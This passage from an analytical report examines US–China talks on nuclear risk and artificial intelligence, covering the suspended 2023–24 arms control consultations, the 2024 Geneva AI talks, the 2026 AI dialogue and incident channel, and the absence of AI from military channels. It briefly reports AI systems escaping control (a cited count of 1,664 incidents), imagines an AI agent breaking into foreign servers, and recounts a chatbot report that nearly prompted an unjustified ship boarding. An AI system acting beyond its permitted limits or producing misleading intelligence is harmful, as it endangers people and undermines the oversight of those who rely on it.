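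Fox News quoted Dean as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." This was simpler than the official commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to what happens before the decision. Dean's wording would allow software to judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The official commitment would also require a person to be involved in the judgment, although software could still assist.

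Dean's appeal does not raise the grade for the consultations, because he made it to journalists and suggested the five-power group as the setting rather than the talks with China. It does show that the officials who ran the consultations wanted something from Beijing on AI.

Jenkins's written answers after the hearing are more revealing because Senator Robert Menendez asked her directly about AI and nuclear diplomacy. She replied that the United States continued to encourage China and Russia to join the commitment on human control. Menendez also asked whether AI could become a bargaining chip in arms talks among the three countries. She responded by describing the American political declaration on military AI, which 55 countries had endorsed and China had not. She did not mention the November consultations in either reply, although she cited them in other answers as an occasion when Washington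 had pressed China on nuclear transparency. If the American delegation had also raised AI at the consultations, her replies to Menendez were an obvious place to say so.

Jenkins did see some Chinese interest in the wider subject. She told Senator Todd Young that at a 2023 conference on military AI in the Netherlands, China had spoken of the need to avoid misperceptions arising from the technology. She hoped it might join the declaration. The bureau had no second round of consultations in which to build on China's statement.

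### The suspension

China avoided a second round for months before explaining why. By early April 2024 the American ambassador to the United Nations had complained that Beijing would not engage substantively, and in May Jenkins testified that it had declined a follow-up meeting. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian confirmed this at a regular news conference on 17 July, after media reported the American remarks, according to *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024) in the state newspaper China Daily.

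Lin said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). He said China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round, and that the responsibility lay entirely with the United States. He added that China would still communicate on arms control if Washington respected China's core interests and created the necessary conditions.

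Beijing suspended planning for a meeting that the two sides had never scheduled, but this had the same effect as cancelling the channel.

Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four government-to-government packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting:

- December 2023: military electronics and support, $300 million
- February 2024: military electronics and support, $75 million
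- 5 June 2024: parts for F-16 fighters, $300 million
- 18 June 2024: drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking a target, $360 million

In April, Congress had also provided $2 billion to help Taiwan buy weapons. The dates only partly support Lin's explanation, because China had already turned down a second meeting before the two June packages, which made up almost two-thirds of the total. The earlier sales and the April money might have been enough to cause the refusal, or China might have been reluctant for other reasons and used the June sales as an occasion to announce its refusal.

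State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied the same day that the decision undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. He said China had followed "Russia's lead" in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Russia was refusing nuclear talks until Washington stopped supporting Ukraine. Miller added that the United States was still open to practical steps to reduce risk.

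Besides Taiwan, the two governments disagreed about whether nuclear talks should depend on the wider relationship. American officials wanted to "compartmentalize" nuclear risk, as Sullivan had put it in 2023, and thought nuclear talks mattered most when relations were bad. Lin argued that such talks need a degree of trust, and that arms sales destroy it. China has fewer warheads and is still building more, so it can also wait longer for relations to improve.

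### Why the officers kept meeting

Despite the arms sales, the two militaries held their policy talks, theater commanders' call and maritime talks in the four months after Lin's announcement. China did not publicly explain why it treated the diplomats' channel differently, but the record suggests several reasons.

Xi had promised less on arms control than on the main military contacts. The Chinese readout from Woodside included them but not arms control. Cutting the military talks again would have meant reversing what Beijing had publicly presented as Xi's own agreement, while suspending the arms control consultations broke no comparable promise.

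China also got more from the military talks than from the arms control consultations. The talks gave its officers a regular chance to protest against American patrols, and safer encounters protected Chinese crews as well as American ones. The consultations, as Washington ran them, consisted largely of American questions about China's arsenal. The United States would probably have found the loss of the military contacts harder to accept, because the Biden administration considered them critical for preventing a conflict. Cutting them would therefore have been a stronger protest but also a riskier one.

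The defense channel was not completely separate from the arms control consultations. In November 2024, Dong Jun also cited arms sales when he declined to meet Austin in Laos. American officials told Liang and Kuramitsu that nuclear weapons were on the agenda when Austin and Dong met in Singapore on 31 May 2024. But the Pentagon found its Chinese counterparts extremely reluctant to discuss the subject, so the military talks were no substitute for the consultations.

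### Whether China gave up anything of substance

Many in Washington thought China had given up very little by suspending the talks. Beijing had answered few questions and made no proposals at the meeting, and it had ignored the American paper, so the suspension mostly made an existing refusal official. Risch had reached that conclusion two months earlier, when he told Jenkins that waiting for Russia and China to negotiate was "la-la land" and that China was racing toward nuclear parity while ignoring American requests to talk.

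Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) that the failure had causes on both sides and that each delegation had left Washington disappointed. The Americans had wanted facts about China's forces, while the Chinese had wanted some sign that the United States would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. He read Lin's complaint about the political atmosphere as also covering tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China.

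Kulacki's other evidence came from an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led a Chinese team of 17. The organizer on the American side, David Santoro, said the Chinese had promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. Afterward, one longtime Chinese participant told Kulacki's organization that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had passed. Kulacki thought such opinions had very likely influenced the decision to suspend the official talks.

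This last step is a guess, since Kulacki does not show that any senior official acted on the experts' reports. His broader argument is more persuasive because it fits the dates. Officials who thought the first meeting was not worth repeating would have avoided a second even before the June arms sales.

China also made a proposal of its own in February 2024, when Sun called for the nuclear-weapon states to agree not to use nuclear weapons first. Senator Chris Van Hollen saw this as an opening for talks. Jenkins answered that Washington was not considering the idea at that point and questioned how the policy fitted with China's buildup. The Pentagon had already concluded in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that promising no first use would create "unacceptable risk". Stewart was more willing to talk, and said she would love to ask the Chinese how their policy was consistent with a capacity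 for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands.

Each government turned down the other's preferred subject, but China had more reason to accept the American proposals than the United States had to accept the Chinese one. A launch notification takes little effort, and the other side can see whether the missile flies as announced. Nobody can verify a promise of no first use until a war begins, and the United States would also have to tell allies in Europe and Asia that it would not use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack on them. China's silence is easier to understand if it saw the American proposals as a way to avoid discussing no first use.

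China gave up little existing progress by suspending the consultations, because the one meeting had produced no agreement or working group, but both sides lost the chance of a second round. Stewart's question about launch on warning could have led to a discussion of military AI, because a country that plans to fire within minutes of a warning has a strong incentive to automate part of the analysis. Washington would have learned something from any reply about how China planned to keep people in control.

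### Nuclear talks since the suspension

The two governments had not held another round of the consultations by December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) dates their last meeting on nuclear arms control to November 2023. Officials discussed nuclear weapons informally in 2026, on the sidelines of international gatherings.

There had been some contact of this kind before 2026. Jenkins told senators in 2024 that she had met Chinese officials several times at the margins of other events, but that Washington wanted a sustained, regular dialogue. The 2026 conversations seem to have been more frequent and more focused. They took place in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and the two sides agreed to meet again in October, according to the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The officials discussed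 reducing risks and new ways to verify compliance, but were not trying to draft an arms control agreement.

Their main dispute was about nuclear testing. Washington accuses China of conducting a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of TNT. An explosion that size is tiny for a nuclear weapon but would still violate the treaty banning all nuclear tests. China denies the accusation. In early October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

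Diplomats from the five nuclear-weapon states also met in New York that week. This was the group in which Dean had wanted a statement on human control. In April, France, which was chairing the group, had listed its priorities for the year: reducing strategic risks, halting the production of material for nuclear weapons, bringing the test ban into force and starting talks on strategic stability. The list did not include AI. None of the five governments has described what the diplomats discussed, so France's list is the best available guide to the agenda.

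China's public terms had barely changed since Lin set them out. On 15 October 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, China's embassy in Washington told reporters that arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions for them by respecting China's key interests. The sideline talks suggest that Beijing applied this condition to formal consultations and not to every conversation about nuclear weapons. In such talks it could hear and answer the American accusations without appearing to drop its protest over Taiwan.

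A more formal channel may follow. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced that their governments would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. But Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control talks. The omission could be a real change of position or merely a courtesy to his guests.

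The same month, a delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts in Beijing on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, NTI announced on 12 November. Faulty warning software would fall within that subject, though the announced purpose was broader. The delegation included former senior US officials, but the participants could not commit their governments.

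AI does not appear in the published accounts of the 2026 sideline talks or in the Arms Control Association's account of the Shenzhen statement. The new dialogue would include the United States and the two governments Dean appealed to in 2024, so diplomats could use it to discuss human control of nuclear weapons without creating another forum. As of early December, there was no public sign that any of the three governments had suggested this.

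## Where the two governments discussed AI

Civilians have run all known government talks on AI between the United States and China. Diplomats and White House staff held the first, in Geneva in 2024, and economic officials took over in 2026. No published account of these talks lists a soldier or defense official as a participant.

### The Geneva talks

The talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the summit. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. The Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning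 commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Beijing chose a diplomat who managed relations with Washington to lead its side, rather than an official from one of the technology agencies that Matt Sheehan had expected to compete for the role. This suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a matter of US–China relations. Chhabra's work covered national security, so he could have discussed military AI, but nobody on the Chinese side could have spoken for the PLA.

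According to the White House, each side explained its approach to AI safety and risk, and the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, China protested American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to take the main role in governing the technology.

"Misuse" could include military uses. Before the meeting, American officials had told reporters that China was rapidly deploying AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors, in ways they thought threatened the United States and its allies. Twelve days before the meeting, the State Department had also asked Beijing to promise human control of nuclear weapons, so Chhabra or Center may well have repeated that request. Both governments' accounts name AI as a topic of the Geneva meeting, but neither mentions weapons or armed forces, so the public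 record does not show that military AI was on the agenda.

No second round followed, and neither government fully explained why in public. The Americans came to discuss the dangers of advanced systems and had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not negotiable, but changing those restrictions was China's main goal. After Biden left the presidential race in July and Trump won the election in November, Beijing had little reason to begin a long technical discussion with officials who would soon leave office.

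AI remained a subject for more senior contacts, such as Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi in August 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it the clearest case of military AI reaching the agenda at any level. Like Paul Dean's remark in May 2024, it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than the American, British and French commitment. Neither government has given a detailed account of who negotiated the statement. Sullivan and Wang's channel is the most likely, because AI was on their agenda, while Beijing had suspended discussion of further arms control consultations and the defense ministers had not met since May. There is no known military follow-up.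 Neither side has announced a meeting of officers to discuss what human control requires, and accounts of later defense talks do not mention the statement.

### Economic officials take over

The next government talks on AI came more than two years after Geneva. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but it is unclear how much of the later AI agreement began there. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the May and September summits but doesn't say which summit produced it. Even if the presidents discussed AI in May, their officials seem not to have held separate talks on it until September, because the Chinese government described that month's exchange as the first.

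That exchange took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met to prepare for Xi's state visit, joined by Jamieson Greer, Trump's top trade official, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). It was the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Four days later, China's Ministry of Commerce said that He and Bessent, who led the two sides, had held their first dialogue on AI during the round. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry placed the dialogue "under" the trade consultations and said that follow-up work would continue within them.

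The officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on setting up a line for incidents. Neither government is known to have published a full list of participants, so a defense official may have attended as an adviser.

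Both governments had assigned the talks to much more senior officials. Yang had run one department of the Foreign Ministry, while He is a vice premier and can call on several civilian ministries. But China's cabinet does not command the PLA, and the Treasury has no authority over American forces. Moving AI to the economic channel therefore gave the talks more political weight but brought them no closer to the people who operate military systems.

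AI might have ended up with these officials for practical reasons. Private companies build most of the advanced models, and economic ministries deal with those companies every day. Bessent and He also had a working channel from negotiating the trade truce, and enough standing with their presidents to add a new subject.

The choice also carried a risk, because China's main grievance about AI is economic. The Geneva talks had shown that a discussion of safety could easily turn into an argument about American restrictions. Greer addressed this by saying that export controls on chips were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site. On 8 September, before the talks, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", training a model on the output of someone else's. The Chinese government responded to the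 accusation but still sent its team to New York.

### What the September summit agreed

The White House released its summary of Xi's visit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, and Xinhua published China's the next day. On AI, the two texts are unusually close:

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
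| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Military uses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report that quotes the fact sheet, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua. The word "next" in both texts implies that the governments counted the New York talks between Bessent and He as the AI Dialogue's first exchange.

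The texts differ most in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it shows that one government's account of what both agreed can be unreliable even on a simple point.

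The agreement was modest. An exchange of views commits neither side to change anything, and talks on "benefits" could be limited to medicine and education. Just before the White House published its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The later texts went somewhat further by establishing a dialogue and setting a date for it. On 29 September a Chinese government spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to keep up exchanges through that dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

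### Whether the November round took place

Bessent set out American aims for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

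The first subject is mainly about commercial models. The second could include weapons, and a country that had accepted the Lima statement would find it hard to object to discussing them. But in the reported passages Bessent did not mention the armed forces or nuclear weapons, and a Treasury secretary would have needed the Pentagon's help to say much about either.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, and both sides said afterward that AI had come up. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He told NBC that there should be "at least minimum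 guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated news report.

The presidents discussed AI, but there is no public sign that a separate round of the AI Dialogue took place by the end of November. The Chinese account of the summit does not mention one, although it does report other planned work, an "action plan" for the relationship. If Bessent and He had held a second AI exchange, the Chinese Commerce Ministry would probably have announced it, as it did the first, four days after it happened. The ministry was also prompt about the Board of Trade, another body that the two countries set up in 2026. The board first met by video on 13 November, and the ministry announced the meeting within a week.

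The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's statement that the leaders' meeting itself would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met on the sidelines in Shenzhen without publishing anything. In either case, the November contacts produced no known decision. Nobody has said what the minimum guardrails are, which models they would apply to or who would write them.

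Trump had given little reason to expect more. In September he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and on the day he met Xi he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Three days before the meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced American chips. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with an easier subject, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

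On 23 November, Brookings held a discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. The two presidents were next expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### The AI incident channel

The incident channel is meant to let each government warn the other when one of its AI systems causes serious trouble or looks likely to. The government that receives the warning can then protect itself and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, published on 17 November. The article noted that public statements left out who would staff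 the channel and what would happen after an alert.

Bessent has been the channel's main American advocate, but the Treasury would not necessarily answer its calls. Huxiu's commentary said in late September that China had not clearly assigned that job to anyone. A warning is useful only if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. A finance official who learned at midnight that an American AI agent was breaking into Chinese servers would still have to find the right cybersecurity office.

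The threshold for reporting an incident is just as important. Huxiu cited a count by the British organization CLTR of 1,664 incidents by the end of August 2026 in which AI systems had escaped control, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Officials would soon ignore a channel that carried all of them. Huxiu said the main open question was who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. A government that decides for itself can hide embarrassing incidents, but one that can demand warnings from the other side can use the channel to ask about its rival's most sensitive technology. The commentary said that China insisted on reciprocity so that Washington could not define the threshold alone.

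Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link connected the leaders who controlled the two largest nuclear arsenals, and either could use it for anything he thought urgent. Bessent's description is closer to the 1986 international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. Under it, a state must report a reactor accident if radiation could reach another country. Reporting a nuclear weapon accident is voluntary, but the five recognized nuclear powers, including China and the United States, said they intended to do so. The AI channel could similarly require the two governments to report civilian incidents and let them choose whether to report military ones.

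Nothing public yet indicates whether the channel covers military systems. Neither government's text includes or excludes them. Bessent's references to "models" and the channel's place beside an economic dialogue suggest that he mainly had commercial systems in mind.

### A near miss with a Chinese ship

A case from the spring of 2026 shows why the gap matters. CNN reported on 18 September, citing four sources, that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to help analyze a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war between the United States and Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American commanders believed it, aircraft took off, and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found the intelligence unsound, and the military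 called off the operation. Huxiu retold the story in its commentary. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu's commentary treats this near miss as the direct cause of the incident channel. It notes that CNN published the story on 18 September, Bessent and He met on the 20th, and the two governments announced the channel within a week of that meeting. These dates are weak evidence, since officials would normally prepare the agenda well in advance, and neither government has publicly linked the near miss to the channel. The near miss could still have influenced the American side, because the officials who knew about it had known since the spring. The CNN report may also have made the channel harder to drop from the agenda.

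If American forces had boarded the ship, Beijing would have wanted an explanation within hours and would probably have gone first to the American embassy or the defense telephone link. The AI incident channel might then have helped by letting Washington explain that the boarding was a mistake based on faulty AI analysis, not a decision to seize Chinese ships. But the office running the channel would have needed that information from Special Operations Command, which would have been reluctant to describe its intelligence methods. Beijing might also have dismissed the explanation as an excuse, since it could not have checked it.

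The near miss would have been even less likely to produce a warning. Nobody boarded the ship and China apparently had not noticed, so reporting the error would have given Beijing a new grievance. Yet near misses are often the most useful cases to share, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Airlines and regulators have long exchanged such reports, but Washington and Beijing do not trust each other nearly enough for their militaries to do the same.

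### How the channel compares with the military memorandum

News reports in September often paired the AI incident channel with the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, which has a similar purpose but is managed separately. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, opened with both. It quoted Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the calmer relationship last.

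| Question | AI incident channel | Military memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Bessent has led for the US; no Chinese office named | The two militaries |
| What is it for? | Warning of serious AI incidents | Communicating in a military crisis and preventing one |
| What triggers its use? | "Serious" incidents, not defined | Not published |
| Does it cover military AI? | Not stated | Not stated |
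| State in early December 2026 | No sign that it is operating | No sign that the two sides have signed it |

After an accident with a military AI system, both governments would want to use both the military and civilian channels. The military line would be better for stopping an incident from getting worse, because officers know how to report a collision or a boarding and can speak to the forces involved. The civilian channel could reach the companies and agencies that understand a faulty model, so it would be more useful for finding out what went wrong.

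They would therefore have to connect the two lines. The simplest way would be for each side's military duty officer and AI incident office to pass calls to each other, with the military line taking priority whenever forces are in contact. The governments could agree to this without discussing how their weapons work. The people negotiating the two documents would have to talk to each other, though, and there is no public evidence that they have.

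Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. China's refusals to take calls on the defense telephone link support their argument. An AI line that the two governments had used only for tests would probably work no better. Regular warnings about minor incidents would give its staff practice and make a call less alarming, so there is a case for setting the threshold for warnings fairly low at first, despite the risk of cluttering the line.

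### Where officers and former officials talk about military AI

Discussion of military AI is easier to find outside formal government talks. Of these settings, the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing is the closest to the PLA, because the Chinese military runs it and serving officers attend. Military AI has been a subject there for years. Remarks at the 2018 forum by Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco, were more frank than anything in Chinese accounts of the official defense talks. He predicted that no people would fight on future battlefields and that weapons able to kill without human direction would be common by 2025.

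The Pentagon officials who attended the forum in 2024 and 2026 could hear what Chinese officers said about AI and talk to them between sessions. This does not amount to a negotiation, and neither government has said that its officials discussed AI with the other's there. Speakers at such events address a large foreign audience, and an executive like Zeng has a commercial reason to predict an automated future.

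Both governments have also attended the international conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document that included human control over nuclear weapons. Xi accepted a similar principle in Lima two months later. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the declaration. Defense officials from both countries attend these meetings, but the texts are for dozens of governments and do not deal with encounters between American and Chinese forces.

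The most sustained unofficial effort began in 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and security. Its leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In a joint essay in 2020, they called for the two countries to work out rules for AI in weapons. The participants later produced a glossary of AI terms in both languages. Shared definitions matter because negotiators who did not know how narrowly China defines an autonomous weapon could agree to a ban without realizing that the two sides meant different weapons.

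Participants in these dialogues can discuss cases that serving officials avoid, such as what should happen when a drone ignores a warning. They do not have to defend a government position and can abandon a bad idea without embarrassment, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. Retired officers also lose touch with current systems, and Chinese participants usually need official approval to attend, so their views may be less independent than they appear.

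It is difficult to tell how much of this work reaches official talks. The Lima statement resembles ideas that experts had discussed for years, but the State Department was also promoting human control through its own diplomacy. In 2026 the unofficial discussions seem to have followed the official ones. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on an October event at Brookings about how to make the new government dialogue work. NTI's unofficial talks in Beijing in November were about nuclear weapons, which the AI Dialogue has not publicly taken up.

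## Why AI appears so little in the military talks

The Pentagon did try to discuss AI with the PLA, at least before the freeze of 2022. In a 2022 CSIS commentary, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that the Pentagon twice asked the PLA for talks on reducing the risks of military AI while he was at the center. Both times, the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda. Allen wrote that the requests and refusals were unclassified, but that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

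This account comes from one former official, Allen, who wanted readers to blame China for the lack of talks. But he was well placed to know, and Ely Ratner complained in 2024 of a similar refusal to discuss the PLA's modernization. Allen did not say which channel the Pentagon had used. It was most likely the policy talks, because the two sides use them to plan other meetings.

The requests came before the Woodside summit, so they do not change the rating of "no public trace" for the channels restored afterward. But they rule out the simplest explanation, that nobody had thought of raising AI. Four other explanations remain, including Chinese reluctance, which has two versions that need separate tests.

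| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Division of labor: civilians handle AI and officers handle encounters | Military AI comes up in civilian talks or between the presidents |
| Chinese reluctance: distrust of safety rules | The PLA turns AI down whenever Washington proposes it |
| Chinese reluctance: leverage over Taiwan | AI drops out after arms sales and returns when relations improve |
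| American limits: law, secrecy and other priorities | The Pentagon rarely proposes AI |
| A misleading record | Evidence of discussions emerges later, in testimony, leaks or memoirs |

### Why the PLA distrusts safety rules

Freeman and McFarland (2026) explain in *Seatbelts for Speeders* why China objects to crisis hotlines and codes of conduct. American officials see these as ways to keep an accident from turning into a war. Chinese leaders would rather US forces stayed away from China, and they think these measures legitimize US operations nearby and make them safer. That added safety may encourage US forces to take more risks, as a seatbelt may encourage a driver to speed.

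Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick phone call could waste those chances. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't be as open as the United States because it is much weaker. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring Washington. The Chinese system also gives lower-level officials little authority, and anyone who talks to Americans before the leadership has settled its response risks being accused of foreign influence.

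The history of urgent calls fits this account. In 1998 the two countries announced a telephone link between their presidents. A year later, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. After the 2001 aircraft collision, China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. The defense telephone link did work in the fall of 2020, when General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed that call because it feared an imminent American attack.

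Such distrust could easily have led the PLA to refuse talks on AI. A rule for drones that encounter Chinese ships would make American drone patrols safer, and discussing software testing would require the PLA to describe systems it prefers to hide.

The PLA accepts some safety rules. It agreed on rules of behavior with the US military in 2014, and officers from both sides still review them every year. Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, overstated the resistance when he wrote, in an essay quoted by The Watch, that the Chinese had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". The 2014 rules cover things that a ship's captain can see or hear. A discussion of AI would soon reach the software inside the ship, so secrecy probably explains the refusals better than a general dislike of rules.

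Milley's call also suggests that the PLA might become more interested in discussing AI if it came to fear American mistakes. It had more reason to fear them in 2026. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, reported that US forces were using AI more extensively against Iran than in any previous war. One AI-written report during that war nearly led them to board a Chinese cargo ship. The Chinese analysts Wang cited before the May summit thought that Trump and Xi, rather than military officers, might set up channels on the risks of military AI.

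### Why leverage over Taiwan explains less

Beijing suspended the arms control consultations in July 2024, citing arms sales to Taiwan. Those sales do little to explain why AI is absent from the maritime talks. Officers held five more sessions after the suspension, so Beijing was evidently willing to let them talk, but no published account of those sessions mentions AI.

Relations improved in the fall of 2026, when Xi made a state visit to Washington, the crisis communications group met there, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai. AI still was not publicly mentioned in the military channels, which suggests that China had not been withholding the subject as a protest.

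The earlier refusals are also hard to explain as protests. Before Pelosi went to Taiwan, the PLA had already turned down both of the requests Allen described, and it had done so privately. Dong Jun's refusal to meet Austin in Laos made news around the world, whereas almost nobody knew that the PLA had refused to discuss AI until Allen wrote about it.

Leverage may still have had an indirect effect. The policy and maritime talks were still shut in November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The presidents therefore had no working military forum for the subject, even if they had wanted officers to discuss it.

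### How civilians came to handle military AI

AI was on the civilian side of the agenda at Woodside and during Jake Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024. China has sent diplomats even to conferences on military AI. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led its delegation to the February 2026 conference in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

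The clearest example came on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements. The Pentagon, whose forces would have to carry out the agreement, made no known announcement of it.

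Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first applied it to "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. All three go beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the narrower versions would probably not apply to a drone that rams a destroyer by mistake, and they might allow software to choose targets once a person had approved the operation.

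Xi might not describe the agreement in the same way. Trump said the two had not defined their "minimum guardrails", and in Xinhua's account Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control, without mentioning the military. The published evidence therefore supports grading military AI at the Shenzhen summit as "named by one side".

American and Chinese officers held maritime talks in Shanghai that same week. Their superiors would have had little time to pass on anything the presidents agreed, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test of whether officers take it up.

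These events fit a division of labor well, but they don't show what caused it. The military channels aren't strictly limited to certain subjects, as the wide range covered at the 2024 policy talks showed. The PLA's refusal to discuss AI also came before the governments had assigned the subject to any other channel. Washington may have turned to diplomats partly because the PLA would not discuss AI, although neither government has said so.

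China's political structure may also explain why the presidents have taken the lead. Allen warned in a CSIS publication that the Foreign Ministry cannot speak for the PLA with authority, because the ministry belongs to the government and the PLA belongs to the Communist Party. Xi heads both the state and the party, so his agreement is the surest way to commit the PLA. The two most important US–China statements on military AI, in Lima and Shenzhen, both came out of summits.

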